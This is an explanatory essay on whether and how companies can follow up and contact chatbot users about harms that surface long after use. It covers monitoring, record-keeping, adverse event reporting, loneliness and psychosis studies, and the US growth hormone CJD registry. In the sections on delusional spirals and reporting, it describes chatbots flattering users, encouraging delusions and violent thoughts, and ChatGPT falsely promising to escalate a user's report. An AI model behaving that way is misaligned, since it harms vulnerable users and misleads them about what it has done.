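# Following up and contacting users about AI harms that appear long after release

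## What follow-up and contact duties are

Follow-up and contact duties require whoever makes or supplies a product to keep checking what happened to the people who used it, and to tell them if it turns out to have harmed them. Medicine has had such duties for decades, for some drugs and for donated blood. Equivalent duties for artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots are still largely unsettled, and these products differ from medicines in ways that make follow-up harder. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users, and the company may know little about them beyond an email address. The company may also replace the version they talked to within weeks.

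Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot in March. Two million accounts use it over three months, and then the company replaces it for reasons unrelated to safety. Three years later, researchers find that the March version harmed some of the people who talked to it. By then some of those people have closed their accounts, changed their addresses or died, and most of the rest never knew there was a March version. The company may have a legal or ethical duty to tell them, but whether it still can depends mostly on what it stored three years earlier, when nobody suspected harm.

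### When a harm counts as late

A late-emerging harm is one that appears, or that someone traces to its cause, long after the person used the system. Two different delays can contribute to that gap. *Latency* is the time between exposure and the first sign of harm. Exposure means using, or being subject to, a particular version of a system in a particular period. *Discovery lag* is the time between the first harm and the moment someone links it to the product.

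Suppose the March version told some users that they could safely stop taking a prescribed medicine, and a few of them fell ill within two weeks. The latency is then at most two weeks, and nearly all of the three years is discovery lag, because the doctors who treated them had no reason to ask about a chatbot. Better detection would have shortened the lag, and a message sent after three years comes too late for most of the injured. Now suppose that the version drew some teenagers away from their friends, and the damage to their mental health first showed after two and a half years. Monitoring in the first two years would not have found an injury, because none was visible yet. Follow-up would have had to last longer than the latency to detect the harm.

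Toxicology has the extreme cases of latency. According to the review *Cancer and Environmental Xenobiotics*, leukaemia from chronic benzene exposure may develop within a few years, while cancers from asbestos often take several decades, even after the exposure has stopped. For medicines, the published intervals usually run from launch to first report, so they include both latency and discovery lag. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review, reports a median interval of 10 years, with a range from under one year to 38. The median was 5.5 years for drugs that damaged the heart and 15 years for drugs that people came to abuse. AI harms that work through habit might also be slow to surface, though one class of slimming drugs is weak evidence about chatbots.

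Epidemiologists divide latency, in the broad sense, into two periods. *Planning and Conducting Clinical Research*, a methods guide, defines induction time as running from *sufficient* exposure to the occurrence of the disease, and the latent period as the time when the disease is present but silent. Sufficient exposure is hard to date when exposure accumulates. A single bad answer about a medicine has a date, and the company need only know which version gave it, but dependence on a chatbot builds up over repeated use. Someone who tried the March version for ten minutes and someone who talked to it for four hours a night both count among the two million accounts, and the company cannot tell them apart if its records show only "used the March version". The heavy user probably moved on to later versions as well, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the March version.

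A harm can reasonably be called "late" once the usual ways of discovering and remedying it are no longer available, however many months that takes. The version may have been withdrawn, the user may have left, or the company may have deleted its records. With AI products, this can happen in well under a year.

### Five separate duties

Calls for companies to "follow up" on AI harms can mean any of five things. Each can exist without the other four.

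| Duty | In the two-million-account case | How it can stand alone |
|---|---|---|
| To monitor | Look for patterns of harm among people who used the March version | The company studies anonymised data and could not name one affected user |
| To keep records | Store which accounts used the version, and when | The company keeps the list for ten years and never examines it |
| To report to an authority | Tell a regulator what the company has learned | The regulator gets a confidential report and users hear nothing |
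| To contact affected people | Write to the account holders | Journalists uncover the harm, and a company that monitored nothing writes to whichever customers it can still find |
| To repair or compensate | Pay for treatment, or for losses | A court awards damages to users who discovered the cause themselves |

The duties can be defined separately, but in practice they depend on each other. If a company has a duty to contact people but no duty to keep records, it can delete everything after 30 days and have nobody to contact, without breaking any rule. A record-keeping duty on its own is arguably worse, because it puts every user's privacy at risk and gets none of them a warning about harm. It therefore matters which of the five duties a law imposes. Rules on reporting incidents to regulators do not by themselves ensure that users are notified, and the law on warnings after sale can require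 a warning without ensuring that the company is able to deliver it.

Monitoring has received the most attention in AI policy. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish three kinds of information that arise after a system goes into use: how companies build models into their products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. They call monitoring "interconnected" when it links these kinds of information to one another, so that an incident can be traced to the use that caused it, and links the result to a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a correction to the product. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-level data on drugs with individual doctors' observations and can then change a label or take a drug off the market.

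They want governments to lead, because civil society lacks access to company data and companies have little incentive to share it. They would mostly request aggregate figures, such as the number of users or the volume of use by sector and region. These figures might well show that the March version did harm, but they wouldn't identify the people harmed. None of the paper's four recommendations extends to telling individual users, which is roughly where a contact duty begins.

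### The chain behind a message

For a former user of the March version to benefit from a warning, there must be an exposure record, a means of contact, a signal, a decision and a message, and the recipient must act on the message.

The exposure record shows who used which version and when, but not what they said. If the company tested several versions at once and did not log which account got which, it must write to all its users or to none. The means of contact is an address that still works and still belongs to the same person. The signal is a pattern in reports or data that suggests, but does not yet confirm, that the version caused harm. Without a signal, the company has nothing to tell users, even if it can reach all of them.

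Then someone has to decide that the signal is strong enough to act on, which can be slow even for experienced regulators. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviewed drugs that regulators or makers pulled from sale and found a median gap of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Earlier reports did not bring correspondingly quicker action. This delay adds to latency and discovery lag.

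The message can also fail. An email about a chatbot the recipient last used three years ago looks much like a scam. The recipient also needs something to do, such as restarting a medicine or seeing a doctor. If there is nothing they can do, the bad news may still have value to them, but it does not reduce the harm.

Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose, with made-up percentages, that the company has exposure records for 80% of the two million accounts and working addresses for 60% of those, and that 40% of the people it writes to open the message. Then 384,000 people have read it. If a quarter of them act on it, that is 96,000 people, just under 5% of the original group. A failure at the signal or decision stage, by contrast, means that no one is warned.

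The links also occur at different times. The company can improve a message after the signal arrives, but it has to create the exposure record and collect the address at the time of use. It would have to do this for every version, including the great majority that will never turn out to have hurt anyone. Most of the argument about cost and privacy comes from this requirement.

### Who holds the links

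The *developer* builds the model or system, and the *deployer* offers it or uses it under its own authority. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but the roles are often split. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that uses OpenAI's GPT-4. They also add another role, the host, which runs the model on its servers, as Microsoft does for a model by the French company Mistral. If the two million accounts had belonged to an app like Duolingo Max, the developer would know what changed in March and the app's owner would know who the customers were, so neither could carry out a contact duty alone.

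Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Cloud companies host many of these copies and receive data about their use. But when someone runs a copy on a private computer, no company has a record of its use, so only a public announcement could warn that person.

*Users* are the people who interact with the system. Companies see accounts, which are a poor proxy for users because a family may share one account and one person may have several. *Third parties* who never used the system are the hardest to reach. For example, a job applicant may not know that a recruiter screened their CV with AI, and only the recruiter has the applicant's contact details.

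### Three lookalikes

Data-breach notices and notices of late-emerging harm both rely on addresses and form letters, and recipients are wary of both. But a data-breach notice warns of danger from whoever has obtained the recipient's data, whereas a notice of late-emerging harm concerns what the product itself did to the recipient.

Live crisis intervention happens inside the chat. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised that ChatGPT would do more to direct users in distress to local helplines when it has their location. Such an intervention responds to what the user is typing, while they are still present, so the company doesn't need a stored record or a contact address. It doesn't help someone whose trouble begins two years after their last session.

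The third lookalike is the duty to warn *other people* about a dangerous user. It causes the most confusion because lawyers also call it a "duty to warn." It comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his clinicians that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is likely to attack a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that now impose such a duty and another 17 that permit therapists to disclose threats.

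Lior, a law professor, asks whether AI companies should owe something similar, prompted by the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, human reviewers examined it, and the company closed it. OpenAI did not tell the police because, as O'Leary put it, reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral and says it would refer the same account to the police today. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but published no baseline to compare them with.

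Victims, families and the province are suing in California. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and that management refused. No court had tested that claim when Weichel (2026) reported it in September in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises TechCrunch's coverage, reports that in December the company asked the courts to dismiss the suits and denied that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. The company also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. On that account, ChatGPT intervened often during the chats, and the dispute over warning is about whether OpenAI had a duty to contact anyone outside them.

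Lior argues that the duty is in one respect easier to extend to AI companies than it was to impose on therapists, because companies do not owe users the same strict confidentiality. Extending it would also let courts ask an ordinary negligence question without deciding whether a chatbot is a defective "product". She concedes that even trained clinicians predict violence badly, that violent talk online is common enough to produce many false alarms, that there is often no named victim, and that a broad duty could push companies to monitor millions of people.

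A duty to contact users about late-emerging harm avoids several of these problems. It requires no forecast about any individual, because the evidence is a pattern across many people after the fact. Nobody has to break a confidence either, because the message goes to the user and is about the product. The two kinds of complaint can overlap in real cases, and the plaintiffs in the Van Rootselaar case object to both the product and the company's silence. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge, in ordering the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 3 December, described ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue".

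One of Lior's objections applies fully here. If knowledge of a danger triggers the duty, a company can avoid the duty by not looking for dangers. She expects courts to reject wilful blindness where there is clear evidence of serious harm. When harm emerges late, that evidence may not exist for years, partly because nobody looked, so a duty to contact people probably also requires a duty to monitor and keep records.

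## Harms from AI that appear late, and how they are detected

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so even its earliest users have had only about four years to develop a problem. The longer studies of chatbot users have followed them for about a year. Nobody could yet have observed a harm that takes ten years to appear. The existing evidence mostly concerns harms that began within weeks or months but were discovered later.

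### Decisions, skills, advice and code

Automated decisions about people have produced the clearest long delays. During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit applications for closer checks, and one input was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory only in 2020. Such a model affects applicants quickly, through a stopped payment or a demand for money, but a family can't detect the bias from its own letters. Finding it requires comparing thousands of files, so nearly all of the delay is discovery lag. A public agency does at least have the names and addresses of the people it made decisions about.

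One well-known study examined whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They analysed only the 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it harms patients whose missed adenomas become cancer years later. A record of who was exposed to the AI would leave these patients out, because their examinations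 didn't use it.

Much more is known about how often people ask chatbots for advice than about how often wrong advice injures them. Practical advice is now the most common kind of request to ChatGPT, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Injuries come to light through individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about giving up table salt and then replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. Legal and financial mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. For example, an error in a will drafted with a chatbot may be discovered only after the user has died.

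Researchers have shown that AI-written code often contains security flaws, but they have shown little about how long those flaws take to cause harm. For its *GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode (2025) gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Newer models may do better. Such a flaw does no damage until an attacker finds it, perhaps years later, and the victims are then the customers of whoever used the code. These customers have no account with the AI company and would have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

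### Dependence and loneliness

Researchers have tested loneliness more directly than any other candidate harm, using randomised trials. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT to stop using AI assistants. Roughly half, chosen at random, stopped for fourteen days and the others for one day, while software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell further in the fourteen-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Two weeks after the trial period, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations.

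Most of these people used ChatGPT for productivity rather than company, with 84.4% naming productivity as their most frequent use. Some said afterwards that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an AI, and the fourteen-day group reported meeting more people in person. The most likely explanation is that useful answers from a chatbot had been replacing small interactions with other people.

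The trial also contains two hints that effects may be delayed. First, people who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. Second, the two groups differed in how competent and autonomous they felt two weeks after the fortnight ended, but not at its end, so a study that stopped on day fourteen would have missed the difference. I would not put much weight on the second hint because only 442 of the 625 participants answered the last survey, and the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, so the late difference may reflect current habits. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state at either point.

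Randomized trials of chatbot use have found less evidence of harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days, and the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks, and the assignments made no significant difference. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot did end up more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so this doesn't establish that the extra time caused the dependence. Fang and colleagues also point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

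In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths of this change, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 percentage points. Over the month, their sadness at these endings grew, and they found the conversations less engaging. They gained no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. Growing attachment and fading enjoyment are roughly what one would expect to see before a late harm, but four weeks is too short to know whether the harm follows.

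In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. They contacted the users again an average of 12 months later, and 439 (37%) responded. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, which mostly went along with spending less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues measured this later use and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first.

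Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times, so they could say more about whether isolation or chatbot use came first. Of 2,149 participants, 979 completed every round, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Feeling more isolated in one round predicted more social use of chatbots in the next, four months later, and more social use likewise predicted more isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict further disconnection.

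There is fair evidence that ordinary use of AI makes some people slightly lonelier, but only weak evidence that this harm appears late. Dependence that builds over years is plausible but untested.

### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user develops a false belief over many messages while the chatbot encourages it. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced for nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. The harm in a case like this takes weeks to appear. Discovering it takes longer, because it is hard to tell whether a case is an isolated tragedy or part of a pattern.

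OpenAI has described conversations of this kind as "extremely rare". In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal intent (The Star, 2025). *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* also gives a figure of 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 in each of the other two groups. These counts include many people who would have been in trouble without ChatGPT. They are also weekly figures, and the yearly total could be close to them or many times higher, depending on how many of the same people appear each week.

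The number found in hospital records is much smaller. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. For 17 of them, it was a first psychotic episode. The chatbot had mostly amplified existing symptoms, and the reviewers judged that it had set off new ones in only three cases.

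Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. I don't think the two figures can be compared, because the first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the second is a share of all users in a week. The hospital figure is also probably too low, because chatbot use appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or the doctor asks. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter users. The timing is suggestive, but more than half of the search period fell after that release, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness may have been rising. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

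For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. They had an AI model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The users came forward themselves, many through a support group, and the study had no logs from unharmed users, whom chatbots might flatter just as much. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description, not a diagnosis, and concludes that the evidence cannot yet show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

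### Why tests before release miss these harms

Developers test a new model mostly by examining its answers. That can catch a dangerous statement about a medicine, but it could not have caught the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, because the harm lay in what the user stopped doing, and every answer could have been correct. Test conversations also tend to be too short and too ordinary. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for behaviour linked to delusions, notes that existing collections of general chats lack the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users.

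Even a trial on real people before release would usually be too small. Suppose each user has a probability *p* of suffering a harm, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* users suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For researchers to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more cases, this must be at most 0.05. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

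For a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, the rule gives a sample of 30,000 people. At that rate, a product with a billion users would harm 100,000 of them. Researchers also have to follow all 30,000 people for longer than the latency. With the retention that Zhang and colleagues achieved over a year, they would have to enrol about 81,000 people to have 30,000 left at the end. This assumes that harmed people are no more likely to drop out than anyone else.

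The rule also works in reverse. If nobody in a group of *n* suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If no one became psychotic in a four-week trial of 2,028 people, the true rate over those four weeks could still be as high as about 1 in 676, and the trial would miss any cases that began later.

Finding one case is also not enough to establish its cause. If 3 people in 10,000 would fall ill within two years anyway, and the product adds 1 in 10,000, researchers would expect 12 cases among 30,000 users. The product would have caused three of them, but researchers could not tell which three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3 and 4 in 10,000, they would need about 550,000 users and as many people for comparison, a sample size available only after release.

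### How reports become a signal

The cheapest way to look for harms among millions of users is to collect spontaneous reports, which people send in when they suspect that a product harmed someone. A single report rarely proves that the product caused the harm, so drug-safety analysts look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator has collected reports about the chatbot version released in March and about other versions.

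| Reports about | Stopped a medicine and fell ill | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March version | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other versions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 400 reports about the March version, 40 (10%) concern medicines, compared with 200 of 10,000 (2%) for the other versions. Dividing 10% by 2% gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 5. A common rule of thumb in drug safety counts a ratio of 2 or more as a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. The March version easily meets these criteria, so someone should now read the 40 reports.

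The table counts only people who reported something, not the millions who used a version without reporting, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the March version is five times as dangerous. Publicity can also change the ratio without any new injuries. If a news story prompts another 60 people to report old problems with medicines after using the March version, the ratio rises to almost 11. The method can also miss a real danger. If every version gives the same bad advice about medicines, the shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and no signal appears. This is a serious weakness for AI, because successive models from one company may well share a fault such as sycophancy.

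The table is hard to fill in. Few users know which version they talked to, so the company has to look up the account and date in its exposure records to put each report in the right row. Some reports never reach the company. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review, which Adler lists among its false promises. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that reviews alarming chats and cannot keep up.

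### Confirming a signal

To find out whether the March version caused the illnesses, researchers need a *cohort*, a defined group of its users, including the healthy ones, whom they follow for longer than the latency. They also need a similar group who did not use that version, to estimate how many users would have fallen ill anyway. If 400 per million fall ill in the first group and 300 per million in the second, the best estimate is that the version caused 100 cases per million. The comparison is fair only if both groups had the same risk to begin with, and with AI there are several reasons they may not have.

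Troubled people may seek out chatbots. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness leads to chatbot use, so researchers who simply compared users with non-users would blame the chatbot for loneliness that came first. Epidemiologists call this *reverse causation*. It could affect the hospital cases too, if someone in the first days of a psychosis starts talking to ChatGPT all night. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring people's health before exposure, which means starting before anyone suspects the product.

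People also change versions and combine products. A study of a whole year's chatbot use would dilute any effect of three months with the March version. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, and no single company's records would have covered them all. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, urges clinicians to ask patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose. If clinicians recorded the answers, researchers would have part of the history that no company holds.

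People who do not use AI are becoming harder to find. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes use as spreading across countries and deepening among existing users. Those who abstain probably differ from everyone else in age, work and attitudes, so they would make a poor comparison group. But a cohort doesn't need abstainers. Zhao and colleagues, for example, compared a long break from AI with a short one. A company that introduces a version gradually could do something simpler by giving it to a random selection of accounts first and recording which ones got it. Random selection would spread lonely people, heavy users and users of rival products evenly between the groups. Comparing the groups would show whether the new version was worse than the old one, but not whether both were harmful. Once everyone has the new version, the difference in exposure stops growing.

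Even with a perfect list of who used which version, the company would not know who fell ill. Medical registries solve this by checking on patients at set times. An AI company would have to ask its users or link their accounts to health records, and either way it would need to know who its users are.

### The case for adverse event reporting

Cohort studies are expensive, so a reporting system is a reasonable place to start. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes the fullest case for one. Developers know far more about their products than regulators do, and many risks depend on circumstances that pre-release tests cannot reproduce. A system for reporting *adverse events*, meaning harms or near misses in actual use, would give regulators evidence without requiring them to list every danger in advance.

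Gailmard and colleagues base their design for a reporting system on 21 studies of existing systems and a comparison of 11, covering drugs, vehicles, aviation and computer security. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, which the regulator would revise as it learned more. Users and other businesses could report anything else voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from penalties, since otherwise they would have good reason not to report. Outside researchers would have access to anonymised reports. A good precedent for this access is RADAR, a project that university researchers began in 1998, which uncovered serious drug reactions faster than the US Food and Drug Administration did alone.

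*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends much the same combination of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Three of the four Stanford authors also worked on it, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent support. The California report argues that reporting is comparatively cheap because a company bears a cost only when something goes wrong. It also notes that the US cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on its own compulsory scheme, and that many people fail to report even when the law requires it.

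Gailmard and colleagues point out that a count of incidents means little without base rates, such as how many people used the model and for what. Developers hold those figures and would have to supply them. Bommasani and colleagues state that reporting complements randomised trials and large studies but does not replace them.

Reporting also depends on someone recognising that a reportable event has occurred, which matters more for late-emerging harm than either group allows. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and hope that clear criteria and simple forms will help. Clear criteria would help the family of someone who becomes delusional mid-conversation, but they would do little for a person who has grown lonelier over three years or a patient whose doctor missed an adenoma, because neither has an event to report. The early focus on severe incidents narrows reporting further.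 The Stanford paper's examples are safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches, and slow psychological damage would not obviously qualify.

One of the California suggestions, from Bommasani and colleagues, is that a developer could be exempt from compulsory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This is meant to encourage testing, and it may be a fair exchange for dangers that show up in the laboratory. I would drop it for harms that take a year to appear, because the developer would qualify with tests that could not have found them.

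## How drug follow-up registries work

A follow-up registry starts with a list of people who received a product. Its staff check on all of them at set times, so the registry does not depend on anyone recognising a harm and reporting it. One of the longest-running registries began in the United States in 1985, after the harm had already appeared, and officials had to assemble its list from doctors' files.

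### The growth hormone programme

From 1963 to 1985, a US government programme supplied growth hormone to children who were not growing normally. Growth hormone from animals does not work in humans, so laboratories extracted the hormone from the pituitary glands of dead people. Hundreds of doctors gave it to about 7,700 children, for an average of about three years. *National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)*, a fact sheet from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, explains that to protect the children's privacy, the government did not ask for their names.

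In early 1985, officials learned that three young men who had received the hormone had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), an incurable brain disease. About one person in a million develops CJD each year, and most are over 54. At that rate, a group of 7,700 people would have one case roughly every 130 years, so three deaths were a strong signal even without a comparison group. The harms that researchers suspect AI of causing, such as loneliness and psychosis, are common without it, so three cases among AI users would not be evidence that AI was the cause.

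According to the PHS Interagency Coordinating Committee (2001), which oversaw the response, officials decided to halt clinical distribution one week after hearing of the second and third deaths, except for patients whose blood sugar was dangerously low. They then asked doctors and treatment centres for names and addresses so that they could warn the recipients.

The doctors supplied 6,272 names. About 1,400 people, 18% of the total, remained unidentified, so the government could only ask doctors to report any CJD they saw among former recipients. It has since confirmed 36 cases, five of them in the unidentified group.

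Five cases among the 1,400 unidentified recipients is a rate of 0.36%, compared with 0.49% in the named group, which doesn't suggest that many cases went unnoticed. The timing is more worrying, because all 14 cases confirmed since October 2000 were in the named group. By that date the committee had counted 17 cases in the named group and five outside it. If unidentified recipients had been equally likely to fall ill and to come to officials' attention, the chance that all 14 later cases would be in the named group would be about 6%. The groups may have received the hormone at different times, so this is only a hint that cases went unrecognised among people nobody was following.

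### Dates and batches

Like AI models, the hormone changed while it was in use. In 1977 a new laboratory took over production and added a purification step. Nobody who began treatment with the programme's hormone after that change is known to have developed CJD. That alone did not show that the new hormone was safer, because later recipients had generally received less treatment and had less time to fall ill.

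NIDDK's *2010 Meeting minutes* (2010) describe an analysis that allowed for both differences. If the risk had stayed the same, about six of the later recipients would have been expected to develop CJD by then, but none had. Chance alone would produce that result only about once in 400 times. For this comparison, researchers needed to know when people had been treated and when production had changed, but not which vial each child had received.

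Nobody could have traced most recipients to particular vials. The government knew which preparations it had sent to each treatment centre, but many doctors had not recorded which one they gave to a particular child. Where records were incomplete, investigators assumed that a patient might have received everything sent to the centre during treatment. They also injected samples from 76 batches into squirrel monkeys, three per batch, and watched them for more than ten years. One monkey developed CJD. As far as investigators know, none of the patients who fell ill had received that monkey's batch, although incomplete records mean that two of them might have.

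Better records might not have traced the CJD cases to a single bad batch. Before 1977, laboratories often processed the same glands repeatedly, and hormone from one gland could end up in many preparations. The people who developed CJD had also been treated for eight years on average, so they had received many preparations.

British researchers had better batch records and used them decades later to investigate a different disease. *Iatrogenic Alzheimer's disease in recipients of cadaveric pituitary-derived growth hormone* describes eight former recipients. The researchers could identify some of the batches given to four of them. They had already shown that two of these batches could transmit amyloid-beta, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, to mice.

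The American committee doubts that the hormone transmitted Alzheimer's. NIDDK's *Interagency Coordinating Committee on Human Growth Hormone and Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2026) reports that Alzheimer's appears on four of about 1,485 death certificates, roughly the number expected in the general population. Whoever is right, the British team could test the original hormone only because someone had kept both it and the records. An AI developer could do the equivalent only if it kept both the retired model and a list of its users.

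### Deaths from a preventable cause

The most useful finding of the American follow-up was that more growth hormone recipients had died from adrenal crisis than from CJD. *Study of Growth Hormone Treatment & Creutzfeldt-Jacob Disease Underscores Need for Prevention*, a summary from the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, reports 59 deaths from adrenal crisis and 26 from CJD at that stage. Some recipients' pituitary glands also failed to make the hormone that controls the adrenal glands, which produce cortisol. Without enough cortisol, a person can die from an infection as ordinary as a cold, but prompt treatment with hydrocortisone can prevent this.

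Researchers noticed these deaths from adrenal crisis, which growth hormone did not cause, because they were recording every cause of death instead of searching only for CJD. The finding also let officials send recipients far more useful advice than they could give about CJD, which had no treatment and no test that could tell healthy recipients whether they would develop it. Recipients at risk of adrenal crisis could learn the symptoms and keep an emergency injection at home. In its *Health Alert*, NIDDK told recipients that these deaths were preventable and helped them work out whether they were at risk.

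The same research shows how a crude comparison can mislead. *Long-term mortality in the United States cohort of pituitary-derived growth hormone recipients* (2004) counted 433 deaths where national death rates predicted 114. Many recipients died of brain tumours or other conditions that had caused their hormone deficiency, so those totals alone would exaggerate the hormone's risk. Comparisons of heavy chatbot users with the general public could mislead in the same way.

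### Forty-one years of follow-up

CJD symptoms began between 14 and 51 years after the start of treatment. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in pituitary growth hormone recipients in the United States* (1991) reported seven cases and warned that researchers had followed only 10% of the group for 15 years, which was the average incubation period at the time. If follow-up had ended in 1991, it would have found about a fifth of the cases now known.

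The basic method was cheap and required nothing from the recipients. Westat, a research contractor, compared the list of names with the National Death Index, a central file of US deaths. It then obtained death certificates and, where a death looked suspicious, asked relatives to release medical records for neurologists to review. The index was slow, however, and doctors or relatives had reported 20 of the first 22 cases before an index search found them. The committee attributed the early reports to publicity among doctors. The registry was still necessary, both to catch cases that nobody reported and to show how many recipients had not developed CJD.

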